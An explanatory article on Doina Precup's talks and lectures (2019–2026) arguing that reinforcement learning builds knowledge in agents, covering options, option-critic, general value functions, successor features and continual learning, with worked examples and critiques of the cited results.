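# Doina Precup's talks on building knowledge for AI agents through reinforcement learning

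## What Precup argues, and in which talks

Doina Precup is a computer scientist at McGill University and leads Google DeepMind's Montreal research team. Since 2019 she has argued in keynotes and lectures that reinforcement learning, best known for programs that win at Go and chess, is also a way for a machine to build knowledge about its world.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. RL researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. For example, the agent might be a robot in a corridor with a charger at one end. Its *state* at each time step is the square it stands on. It then moves left or right and receives a *reward* of 100 if it reaches the charger and −1 otherwise.

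The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counted for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts three squares from the charger and walks straight there receives rewards of −1, −1 and 100, so its return is −1 − 0.9 + 81 = 79.1. If it first moves one square the wrong way and comes back, its return is about 62.2.

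A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the policy "always head for the charger", the values at three, two and one squares away are 79.1, 89 and 100. If the wheels slip one time in ten and leave the robot where it was, the return varies from try to try. The value is then the average return, which drops from 100 to about 98.8 at one square from the charger.

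In the version without slips, each value can be calculated from the next one. For example, 89 is −1 plus 0.9 times 100. An agent can therefore learn values without waiting for the episode to end. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way toward that sum.

### The claim of 2019

Reinforcement learning (RL) has an obvious purpose in Go or chess, because everyone agrees on what winning is. *Building Knowledge for AI Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Precup, 2019), the abstract of a keynote at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, starts with RL's successes in such games. It then turns to another use for RL, building knowledge representations in agents that learn continually. In continual RL, the agent never finishes learning because its situation keeps changing.

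Agents that learn to play games through reinforcement learning already have a limited form of knowledge. A policy is knowledge of how to act and a value function is a prediction, but both concern a single task and a single signal, the reward. Precup proposes extending both, so that value functions predict other things besides reward, and actions last many time steps and come with models of where they lead. The keynote also discussed the difficult question of how to evaluate an agent whose job includes knowing things.

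In the slides *Building Knowledge with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from the ICCP conference in Cluj-Napoca, Precup calls the two kinds of knowledge *procedural* and *predictive*. Procedural knowledge consists of skills and goal-driven behaviour. Predictive knowledge concerns the effects of actions. She compares it to the laws of physics, but the agent has to learn it from experience.

Precup illustrates why anyone would want this with a robot that cooks poutine, the Québec dish of fries, cheese curds and gravy. In autumn 2019, she told an audience in Montreal that she dreamed of RL becoming powerful enough for such robots. The audience laughed, according to RE•WORK, the company that organised the event. Precup chose cooking because, although few people regard it as a benchmark of intelligence, a cook has to deal with small troubles all the time and keep learning, in a kitchen that is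 far less orderly than a video game. Cooking also takes both procedural knowledge, such as how to fry potatoes, and predictive knowledge, such as how brown they will be in three minutes if the oil stays this hot.

The 2020 slides also list three requirements for the knowledge. It must be *expressive*, able to represent objects, space, people and actions that take a while. It must be *learnable* from unlabelled data, because people cannot annotate everything an agent encounters. And it must be *composable*, so that the agent can plan by combining pieces it already has. For example, a robot that knows how to fry and how to make gravy should not have to start from scratch when asked for a new dish.

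Composability distinguishes knowledge from mere performance more than the other two do. A Go program's value function is very informative about Go positions under the usual rules, but nobody can take out part of the function and use that part to answer a different question.

Synced's *DeepMind Research Lead Doina Precup On Reinforcement Learning*, a press report on the same Montreal talk, adds four abilities an agent should have. It should keep adding to its knowledge and skills, learn efficiently from a single stream of data, reason at several levels of abstraction, and adapt quickly to new situations. Synced presented these as what RL has to offer AI. Precup's later lecture slides list the same four under the heading "From Reinforcement Learning to General AI Agents", which suggests they are goals more than things RL could already do. The slide heading is probably more accurate, since Precup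 also told the Montreal audience how restricted RL still was.

### The talks from 2019 to 2026

Precup kept the same title for talks on this theme for about two years. Precup reused the keynote's title and abstract for a pre-recorded talk to the Women in Machine Learning workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The recording is online (ICML, 2020). The Cluj-Napoca slides also date from 2020, and Precup reused them in McGill's RL course in 2023.

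After that, "continual" replaces "knowledge" in the titles, though the subject is recognisably the same. At a workshop of the NeurIPS conference, Precup (2023), in *Towards a General Blueprint for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that agents build abstractions so that their knowledge carries over quickly to new circumstances. These abstractions include skills that last many steps, affordances (what the present situation makes possible) and partial models, which predict only some features of the world. Precup (2024) gave a NeurIPS keynote on continual RL "in Brains and Machines". The most recent talk is *Continual reinforcement learning* (Precup, 2026), for a meeting of mathematical psychologists. According to its abstract, the talk presents a way to formalise the problem and draws on cognitive science, including the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain pairs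 a fast learner with a slow one.

Precup developed the argument most fully in the closing lectures of the McGill course: *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* (2022), *Never-Ending / Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Precup's name is on all three slide decks.

McGill University's slide deck *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names no author, so it is safest to attribute it to the course. It closely follows the 2024 deck and may be Precup's, but McGill lists two instructors for the 2026 term, Precup and Nishanth Anand, who is a doctoral student supervised by Precup, according to Cohere Labs.

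| Date | Occasion | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | AAMAS keynote, Montreal | Abstract |
| Autumn 2019 | RE•WORK Deep Learning Summit, Montreal | Organiser's write-up; press report by Synced |
| July 2020 | Women in Machine Learning workshop at ICML | Abstract and recording |
| 2020 | ICCP, Cluj-Napoca | Slides |
| 2022, 2023, 2024 | Closing lectures, McGill RL course | Slides |
| 2023 | NeurIPS workshop on open-ended learning | Abstract and video |
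| 2024 | NeurIPS workshop on neuroscience and AI | One-line abstract and video |
| 2026 | McGill RL course, with Anand | Slides without an author's name |
| July 2026 | MathPsych / ICCM | Abstract |

### The small-agent view

In 2019 Precup's case for knowledge rested mostly on the ambition to go beyond games, which are tidier than real life. By 2022 she had a more interesting argument, based on the agent's limitations. Its premise, the *small-agent view*, is that the world is far larger than anything the agent can visit, store or compute.

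Every possible sequence of observations and actions can be represented as an infinite tree. If each node were completely different from all the others, the agent could learn nothing, because no experience would bear on any other. Standard RL avoids this problem with the Markov assumption, which groups paths through the tree into states and holds that the current state is enough to predict what comes next. If there are finitely many states, it is reasonable to assume the agent will see them again. The robot in the corridor visits the same few squares repeatedly, and its estimates improve with every visit.

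Precup drops the assumption that an agent will return to states it has already visited. A small agent follows one path, which covers a minuscule fraction of the tree, and it may never be in the same state twice, but it still has to do as well as it can. What it learns in one state therefore has to be useful in similar ones, which requires a representation of the world that generalises quickly. This makes knowledge necessary for a small agent, whereas the earlier account treated it only as worth having. Precup adds that the agent must learn this representation too, and that it will always be lossy.

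The agent faces other constraints in this view. It has to learn everything from a single stream of observations, actions and rewards. It cannot compute arbitrarily fast, and the world keeps changing while it computes. It also cannot keep all its relevant experience in a replay buffer, the store of past steps from which many RL programs relearn.

On a slide in her 2024 lecture, Precup estimates that a human lifetime contains 20 trillion motor actions, multiplying 100 years by 365 days, 24 hours, 3,600 seconds and 640 muscle activations per second. The product is about 2 trillion, and her 2026 slides repeat the error. This doesn't weaken her argument that people learn from little experience, since human learning looks even more efficient with a tenth of the data. By comparison, an agent with only four actions has more than 4 trillion possible action sequences over 21 steps.

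A small agent also sees only a small part of what determines its rewards. Suppose someone occasionally moves the charger to the other end of the corridor. If the robot can see which end has the charger, the charger's location is part of the state, and ordinary RL works. If it can't, the right action in a given square reverses whenever the charger moves, and the robot has to keep adapting for as long as it runs.

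The 2024 lecture includes an experiment of this sort, from work by Anand and Precup. Their agent moves about an endless grid of coloured objects and sees only an 11-by-11 patch around itself. Green objects are always worth 0.1, while red and blue ones switch between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, without any announcement. Anand and Precup split the agent's value function into two parts that add up:

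$V(s) = V^{P}(s) + V^{T}(s)$

The permanent part $V^{P}$ changes slowly and stores what is generally true. The transient part $V^{T}$ learns quick corrections for present conditions, and the algorithm periodically shrinks it to make room for new ones. Over 2.1 million steps, a standard deep RL agent, DQN, collected less and less reward, while the agent with the split value function kept collecting good objects at the same rate. This is encouraging but modest evidence for the small-agent view. The grid is endless, but it is simpler than a kitchen because it has only three kinds of object and one kind of surprise, which comes on a fixed schedule.

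If no agent can be optimal everywhere, we need to define what counts as doing well. Precup presents this as a progression in three steps. Dynamic programming, the classical method, looks for the best policy in every state. RL concentrates on the states the agent actually meets, which makes a game like Go manageable despite its roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions. The third step is to require only that learning help the agent on the path it will actually take. "Optimality is not an absolute notion", Precup writes, and illustrates this with a child cooking at home and a chef. We don't judge the child's omelette by restaurant standards, because the child has less practice and less equipment.

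That is sensible but hard to turn into mathematics. The 2024 lecture defines the agent's goal as the sum of all rewards from its first decision to a final observation that ends its life, and judges a learning algorithm by the average over many pairings of agent and environment. This specifies what to add up, but not how large a sum one can fairly expect from an agent with given limits. The 2026 course slides list several candidate ingredients for a standard. One compares the agent with the best policy available to someone who knew perfectly what the agent was trying to estimate, and another adjusts the standard to the data the agent happened to get. The slides end with the question of whether these can be combined into one crisp measure. A recap in the next lecture, McGill University's *More on Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the notions of what the agent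 is optimising as still nebulous.

### "Should we think this way?"

Precup gives this question its own slide in the lectures, with a "Yes!" and a "No!" under it. Under "Yes!", the small-agent view matches the conditions in which intelligence developed in nature. It is also realistic, because the agent has to do well in whatever circumstances it has. Finally, it suits both research on general intelligence and present applications such as robotics, health care and energy management.

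Other researchers have reached a similar view from practical concerns. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) object to the common practice of training an agent, freezing it, and retraining it only once its performance has slipped. They argue that if a deployed agent cannot be optimal but does receive a reward signal, it inherently faces a continual RL problem and should never stop learning. Their paper is also an argument, so it shows that others share this view more than it proves the view correct.

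On the no side, Precup asks whether researchers handicap themselves too much by thinking this way, and whether the view goes against the "bitter lesson". Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human insight. Precup summarizes this as more data and more compute leading to better agents. The success at Go is an example, because it took enormous amounts of simulated play.

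A lab with a good simulator can reset an agent to any situation or run thousands of copies at once. Precup thinks that neither method suits never-ending learning, though both may help an agent get started. Yet in the same lectures she asks that an agent's performance improve with more data and compute, and cites the bitter lesson as the model. This is compatible with her small-agent view if "small" means small relative to the world, since a bigger computer makes a better agent and the world is still far bigger. But where a faithful simulator exists, as it does for Go, limiting an agent to one life, without resets or copies, is a real handicap. The small-agent view is more persuasive for kitchens and hospitals, where a faithful simulator is much harder to get.

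Precup has become less sure about *self-reliance*, the idea that an agent's own experience should be enough for it to make sense of the world. It was on the list of desirable properties in 2022 and, still without qualification, in 2023. In Precup's 2024 lecture it comes last, after the words "More debatable", and the main 2026 lecture leaves out the whole list. Precup gives no reason for the change in the slides. A plausible guess is the success of language models, which get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. People also rely on teachers and books, and a child who cooks at home has usually watched someone else do it first. But if an agent is allowed to use knowledge that others have gathered, then RL is only one of several sources of its knowledge, and the 2019 claim covers only what the agent has to find out for itself.

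## Skills that last many steps

Precup's procedural knowledge consists of *options*, which she defined with Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh in a 1999 paper. An option is a skill that lasts many steps. It has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the option may start
- a *policy* to follow while the option runs
- a *termination condition* β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent enters state s

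In the talks, Precup's example of an option is a robot driving forward. The option can start if there is no obstacle in front of the robot, its policy is to go forward, and it ends when the robot gets too close to an object. This is more flexible than a fixed sequence of moves because, if the wheels slip, the robot keeps driving until it is near the object. When one option ends, a higher-level policy picks the next one. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

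### Planning with an option

An *option model* predicts the reward an option will collect and the state in which it will end. With such a model, the agent can calculate the value of starting option o in state s:

$Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$

Here r(s,o) is the expected discounted reward until the option ends, and p(s′|s,o) is the probability of ending in state s′, discounted for the steps it takes to get there. The last term is the value of the best option available in s′. The equation for a single action has the same form, so planning methods that work with actions also work with options.

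Suppose an option takes the robot across a corridor to a doorway in three steps, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9. Its reward model is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and its discount to the doorway is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the doorway is worth 10, starting the option is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. Without the option, the agent has to work back from the doorway one square at a time, computing values of 8, then 6.2, then 4.58.

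The model saves only two calculations here, but the robot can also reuse it. If the robot later discovers that the doorway is worth 20, it can calculate that the option is worth 11.87 without relearning anything about the corridor. Precup wants knowledge to be composable in this way. The model can also account for chance. If the wheels slip one time in ten, its two numbers become averages, about −2.95 and 0.705, and the option is worth about 4.10 when the doorway is worth 10.

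### Where options come from

The simplest way to create options is for an engineer to write them by hand, as is common in robotics. A designer can also choose a subgoal and reward the agent for reaching it. The agent then learns the option's policy by solving a smaller RL problem, but someone still has to choose the subgoals. Many researchers have looked for *bottleneck states* to use as subgoals. These states connect different parts of an environment, as doorways connect rooms. To find them, researchers count how often successful paths visit each state, or look for places where few links join two large groups of states.

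Precup objects to bottlenecks because finding them and learning to reach them both take a lot of data and computation. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) points out that, in the worst case, learning the policy for a subgoal takes as much data and computation as solving the entire task.

Their alternative, *option-critic*, learns the options from the task's own reward while the agent learns the task. The designer specifies only the number of options. The algorithm follows the gradient, meaning that it repeatedly adjusts the options' parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. It uses one gradient rule for the policies inside the options and another for their terminations.

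The first gradient, for the policy parameters θ, is

$\sum_{s,o} \mu(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{o,\theta}(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$

The weight μ(s,o) reflects how often the agent is in state s with option o running, and Q<sub>U</sub>(s,o,a) is the expected return after taking action a there. The rule makes the better actions more likely within each option.

The second gradient, for the termination parameters ν, is

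$-\sum_{s',o} \mu(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_{o,\nu}(s')}{\partial \nu}\, A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$

The *advantage* A is Q, the value of continuing with the option, minus V, the value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 5 and choosing afresh is worth 6, the advantage is −1, and the rule makes the option more likely to end in that state. If the advantage is positive, the rule makes the option more likely to continue.

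Bacon and colleagues tested whether such options help when the task changes. They used Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms joined by doorways, in which a third of moves fail and send the agent to a random neighbouring square. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions. It also learned the original task about as quickly as they did. With four or eight options, the options were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways matter.

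They then gave a deep network eight options in each of four Atari games. It outscored the original DQN, which uses single actions, in Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon. A page on Precup's slides, apparently from an earlier draft, lists Ms. Pacman instead of Zaxxon and compares the scores with the best reported DQN results. In a separate run of Seaquest with only two options, one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

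### Why options shrink

Precup concedes in the talks that options trained only on return get shorter over time, because single actions are enough for optimal behaviour. If reconsidering carries no penalty, an agent can do it at every step without losing any return.

The second gradient rule makes this worse. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V is the value of the best option, so no option can have a positive advantage. The rule can then shorten options but never lengthen them. Errors in the value estimates can also end an option because another one briefly looks better. Bacon and colleagues had to correct for this in the Atari test by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so their Atari scores don't show that return alone produces lasting skills.

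This is a problem for the 2019 claim, because the agent loses its procedural knowledge by getting better at its task. Both remedies in Precup's talks train the termination condition to optimise something besides the task's reward.

#### A cost for switching

Real agents have limited time to think, and choosing an option takes much more computation than following one. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) therefore penalize the agent by a *deliberation cost* η whenever an option ends. In the second gradient rule, A becomes A + η, so an option tends to end only where the alternative is better by more than η. In the example above, setting η to 2 changes the advantage from −1 to +1, and the option continues.

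Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η, compared with η for a one-step option. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the average is about η/9.

Without the cost, the probability of an option terminating quickly rose to 100% in Atari games. Options lasted longer with the cost, and in Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, they ended mainly at intersections, where the player has a decision to make.

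Scores improved too, but they depended heavily on η. In one version of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the score in Hero from 2,625 to 20,100 and in Asterix from 1,950 to 5,400. Raising the cost to 0.03 lowered the scores to 13,490 and 3,000. The right cost also varies with the size of a game's rewards, so it needs tuning. A3C, the single-action algorithm that Harb and colleagues built on, has higher published scores than the 0.02 version in three of the four games they list, though its evaluation used different starting positions. The experiment is better evidence that a cost keeps options long than that long options improve scores.

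#### Predictable endings

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, separate the two jobs completely. The policy inside an option still learns from reward, but the termination condition learns to make the option's final state predictable. It minimises the entropy of that state:

$H(X_f \mid o) = -\sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid o) \log \Pr(x \mid o)$

An option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0, while one that ends equally often in any of four squares has an entropy of 2 bits. Predictable endings also make planning easier, because the agent has fewer possible outcomes to consider.

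Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination-critic with the deliberation cost in Four Rooms, moving the goal among eight locations every 20 episodes. The termination-critic's options ended in small, distinct regions, while those trained with a deliberation cost tended to end either everywhere or nowhere. The termination-critic also learned faster across the settings they tried.

In a second test, they built sets of four options by hand, varied how predictably the options ended, and ran ten rounds of planning for every possible goal. More predictable options generally gave better plans. Even random options beat single actions alone, which suggests that planning benefits from almost any long step. The options the termination-critic learned did about as well as the better hand-built ones with random goals.

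However, an option can end predictably without being useful. One that always ends in the same useless corner also has zero entropy. In practice the algorithm favours frequently visited states, which is sensible in a building with doorways, but those aren't always the states that matter. An option that never ends could also score well without being useful. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't see this happen, but they have no general way of ruling it out.

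### What a situation makes possible

Option-critic learns an option's policy and termination condition but not its initiation set. Bacon and colleagues assume that every option is available everywhere, and they call this perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. Under this assumption, a kitchen robot would waste a lot of effort because it would consider frying food in whatever room it was in.

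Precup and her collaborators approach this through *affordances*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. Water affords swimming to a fish, for example, but not to a land animal. In *What can I do here?* (2020), Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues define affordances using *intents*. An intent specifies the outcome an action should have, as a probability distribution over next states. A state affords the action if the real distribution is within a distance ε of the intended one. In a grid, the intent "move left" succeeds in every cell except those with a wall on the left. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed.

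The agent can then learn a *partial model*, which makes predictions only for the actions a state affords. This saves effort, but it can also improve the plans. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, planning with such a model loses at most

$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|AF|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$

compared with the best policy. R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, n the amount of data, |AF| the number of state–action pairs in the affordance, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal under some model limited to those pairs. The first term in the brackets is the error from intents that don't quite match reality. The second is the error from having too little data, and it shrinks when there are fewer actions to learn about. An agent with little experience may therefore plan better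 if it ignores some of its actions. Ignoring too many has a price, though. In a grid where moves sometimes failed, plans generally got worse as Khetarpal and colleagues made the affordances stricter.

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extends this to options. Its example is a taxi whose options include driving to a particular location, with intents such as picking up a passenger. The taxi can drop someone off only if it is carrying a passenger. Learning affordances and partial option models together improved the agent's final performance and reduced the amount of data it needed.

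Their analysis also gives a reason to prefer long options. One part of the bound on the loss multiplies errors in predicted reward by 1/(1 − discount), using the largest discount among the options. For single actions with γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 10. If every option lasts at least three steps, like the one in the corridor, the multiplier is at most about 3.7.

### Research in 2026

Options trained on return still shrink, and recent work has made the problem look more serious. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) returned to Four Rooms to find out why option-critic improves when it has more options. They found nearly the same improvement when they forced every option to end after one step, so it didn't come from the options' length. In a version where each move carries a penalty of 1, going from one option to eight reduced the average journey from 962 steps to 117 with learned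 terminations, and from 963 to 122 with forced ones.

Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a fault in how the options learn. With the original settings, a single slightly favourable result can make an action more than 99.9% likely, after which the agent hardly ever tries the others. In one set of runs, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of squares. Adding options didn't improve any one of them, but it made it more likely that at least one was right. With eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4% of squares. Liu and Jing also tried making the agent take a random action one time in ten during the second half of training, instead of adding options. In the version that rewards only reaching the goal, this cut the average journey of an agent with a single option from 307 steps to 55.

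They also prove that if the agent uses the same value estimates to end options and to choose them, option-critic moves toward a termination rule that ends every option at every step. They regard the deliberation cost and the termination-critic as stopgaps, though their proof doesn't cover either, because both change what the termination condition optimises. They didn't repeat the 2016 test with the moving goal, but that test used the same grid and the same nearly deterministic policies, so the faster recovery in it is now weak evidence for the value of long skills.

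Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, try to improve the deliberation cost. Theirs varies with the state. It approximates how much better the current option is than the best alternative, and falls to zero when another option is at least as good. They compared it in Four Rooms with fixed costs and with an earlier method whose cost falls the longer an option lasts:

| Method | Average steps per option | Average steps to the goal |
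|---|---|---|
| Option-critic without a cost | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed cost of 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Cost that falls with duration | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Cost based on the value gap | 3.0 | 19.1 |

Journeys were longest when the agent used the longest options, so a skill's duration is a poor measure of its quality. The new method performed best, and its options lasted only three steps. It also adapted faster in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. In the first ten episodes after the goal moved, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% when the cost was fixed. Results varied widely among the ten runs of each method, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

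Another approach leaves the deliberation cost out of the reward. According to *Let it Cook* (2026), which is about agents that learn when to wait, the size of this cost implicitly sets how much performance to give up for fewer decisions. It instead uses an objective that ranks performance and fewer decisions by priority, so there is no trade-off rate to tune.

There seems to be little work on whether language-model agents can discover options that last many steps from reward. The closest is *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which draws on option-critic for networks that send each input to a few of their many specialised parts. It deals with choosing which parts of a network to use, which is quite different from a robot learning a skill such as frying potatoes.

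Shrinking would matter less if an agent could benefit from an option's model without running the option, a separation Precup suggests in the 2023 lecture. To explore, an agent needs options that take it consistently away from where it is. To work out which earlier choices led to a reward (credit assignment), it should probably consider "smarter" options than the ones it is following. The model of such an option is a prediction about something the agent isn't doing, and Precup treats it as one case of a general value function, a broader kind of prediction.

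## Predictions as knowledge, and how to test them

A value function predicts only the reward an agent will collect, usually over a time scale fixed by its discount factor. Precup calls this the usual objection to treating value functions as knowledge. A cooking robot also has to predict many other things, such as how long the oil will take to heat and whether the pot is about to boil over, and these happen on different time scales. Precup replies that the methods for learning value functions work just as well for predicting signals other than reward.

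### From reward to any signal

A *general value function* (GVF) predicts any chosen signal, over any chosen time span, for any policy π:

$v_{\pi,c,\gamma}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} c(S_k,A_k,S_{k+1}) \prod_{i=t+1}^{k} \gamma(S_i) \,\middle|\, S_t = s,\ A_{t:\infty} \sim \pi\right]$

The *cumulant* c is the signal that the GVF adds up in place of reward. The *continuation function* γ gives each state a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far the prediction extends beyond that state. The formula multiplies these numbers along the agent's path, so a state with γ = 0 ends the prediction. If c is the reward and γ is the same everywhere, the GVF is an ordinary value function.

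The question "how many steps to the doorway?" can be expressed with a cumulant of 1 on every step, a γ of 0 at the doorway and 1 everywhere else, and a policy of walking to the doorway. From three squares away, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the wheels slip one time in ten, the expected sum is about 3.3.

Other questions need only a different cumulant and continuation function. If the question is how likely the robot is to reach the doorway before its battery runs out, c is 1 on the step that enters the doorway and 0 on every other step, and γ is 0 at the doorway and when the battery is flat. If the question is how brown the potatoes will be in three minutes, the state includes a timer. The cumulant is the brownness when the timer rings and 0 before that, and γ is 0 when it rings.

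The agent learns a GVF step by step, as it would any value function, but with the cumulant in place of the reward and the continuation function in place of the fixed discount. Nobody has to label the data, because the robot's sensors record the outcomes the agent predicts.

A GVF can use a different policy from the one the agent is following. *Off-policy* methods learn about one policy from the experience of another, so an agent can learn many predictions at once from a single stream of data. Sutton and colleagues used this in 2011 for Horde, an architecture in which many independent learners, called demons, each learn one GVF in parallel. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Horde can predict the values of many sensors and learn policies that maximise them, using constant time and memory per step. A follow-up, *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), notes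 that the first experiments hadn't tested whether Horde could learn at scale in practice.

An option's reward model is also a GVF. Its policy is the option's policy, its cumulant is the task's reward, and its continuation function is γ(1 − β(s)), the ordinary discount times the probability that the option continues in state s. For the option that crosses the corridor in three steps, the continuation function is 0.9 inside the corridor and 0 at the doorway, so the GVF is −2.71, as before. The prediction of where the option will end is a GVF too. An agent can therefore learn where its skills lead the same way it learns other predictions, even for skills it isn't using.

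GVFs are also composable in principle, since the output of one can be an input to another. But the formula is so general that almost anything fits it, and Precup asked in the 2020 talk whether GVFs are useful or just an interesting insight.

### Reusing predictions for a new task

The best evidence in the talks that they are useful comes from *successor features*. Suppose the agent describes each step by a list of features φ. In a grid with two types of object, φ could be (1, 0) when the agent picks up an object of type 1, (0, 1) for type 2, and (0, 0) otherwise. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sum of future features:

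$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$

Successor features are a general value function (GVF) whose cumulant is a list of numbers. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's work in the early 1990s on predicting which states an agent will visit. Some evidence suggests that the hippocampus encodes predictions of this kind.

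If a task's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its successor features:

$Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^{\pi}(s,a)$

The agent can therefore evaluate an old policy on a new task with a little arithmetic. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with *generalized policy improvement*, which picks the action with the highest score under any policy the agent knows:

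$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \max_{\pi}\; w \cdot \psi^{\pi}(s,a)$

Suppose policy 1 seeks objects of type 1, policy 2 seeks type 2, and the agent can go up or right. Its new task is to collect type 1 and avoid type 2, so the weights are (1, −1).

| First action, then policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then policy 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Right, then policy 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
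| Up, then policy 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Right, then policy 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

Each policy goes up on its own task, since 3 is more than 2.5 for type 1 and more than 2 for type 2. On the new task, going right has the best score, 2. Neither policy would have gone right, so the agent behaves in a new way without any new learning.

If the successor features are accurate, the new policy is at least as good on the new task as every policy the agent already had, but it may not be the best possible. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter with two cafés on the way to work, who will never visit one and then the other without already knowing a route that connects them. The method also assumes that the reward depends only on features the agent has tracked, and that actions still have the same effects. If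 someone locks a doorway, the successor features of every policy that uses it are wrong.

Barreto, Precup and colleagues tested the method in a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects of two types and published the results in PNAS. When the agent picks up an object, another appears at a random place. The grid has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible configurations, so the agent has to generalise. It learned one policy for each type of object, along with each policy's successor features, and then had to collect one type while avoiding the other.

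Without any learning on that task, the agent did about as well as Q-learning, a standard RL method, did after roughly 60,000 transitions (single steps of experience). Its performance was more than 70% of what Q-learning achieved after a million transitions. This is impressive because neither of the agent's policies had learned to avoid anything. However, learning the successor features had taken a million transitions, and Q-learning eventually did better.

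In the 2022 lecture, Precup summarises the experiment as a 75-fold improvement in sample size over Q-learning. The published numbers don't support this. The agent used no data on the new task, so there is no ratio to calculate. If we count the million transitions it used beforehand, it needed about 17 times as much data as Q-learning did to reach the same level on one task. The agent saves data only if it reuses what it learned on many tasks. If Q-learning needed 60,000 transitions for every task, the two would have used equal amounts of data after about 17 tasks, and the agent would reach a 75-fold saving after 1,250. If Q-learning used a million transitions on each task, the agent would reach that saving after 75 tasks, but Q-learning would also end up with better policies. Precup's slide doesn't explain the 75-fold figure, and McGill University's 2026 lecture shows the same page of the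 article without the figure.

Barreto and colleagues also helped the agent by choosing its features, one for each type of object, which were exactly what the rewards depended on. They decided which policies the agent should learn first, and when they tried other sets of policies on 19 different tasks, the results depended on the choice. They acknowledge that it is generally unclear how to choose well. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can recombine predictions, but it doesn't show how an agent would find out which predictions are worth having.

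### When the world changes

In that experiment the agent knew its new preferences. But often nobody tells an agent that something has changed, and it finds out only when its predictions start to fail. An ordinary learner then overwrites its old predictions, even if the old conditions will soon return.

Anand and Precup's *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this with the split value function from the endless grid, which has a slow permanent part and a fast transient part. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the procedure step by step:

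1. After every step, the agent updates only the transient part, using the error in the sum of the two parts.
2. It stores the states it visits.
3. When a task ends, it moves the permanent part toward the sum at each stored state, then resets the transient part to zero and empties the store.

Suppose the charger spends half its time at each end of the corridor, and a certain square is worth 80 when the charger is near and 20 when it is far. Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part settles on the estimate with the smallest expected squared error across tasks. In this example, that estimate is the average, 50, and the transient part learns the remaining +30 or −30. When the charger moves, an ordinary learner starts with an error of 60, while the split value function starts with an error of 30 after its transient part is reset. The split value function also forgets less. After a long time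 with the charger far away, the ordinary learner's estimate is 20, which is 60 too low once the charger comes back, while the permanent part is still at 50.

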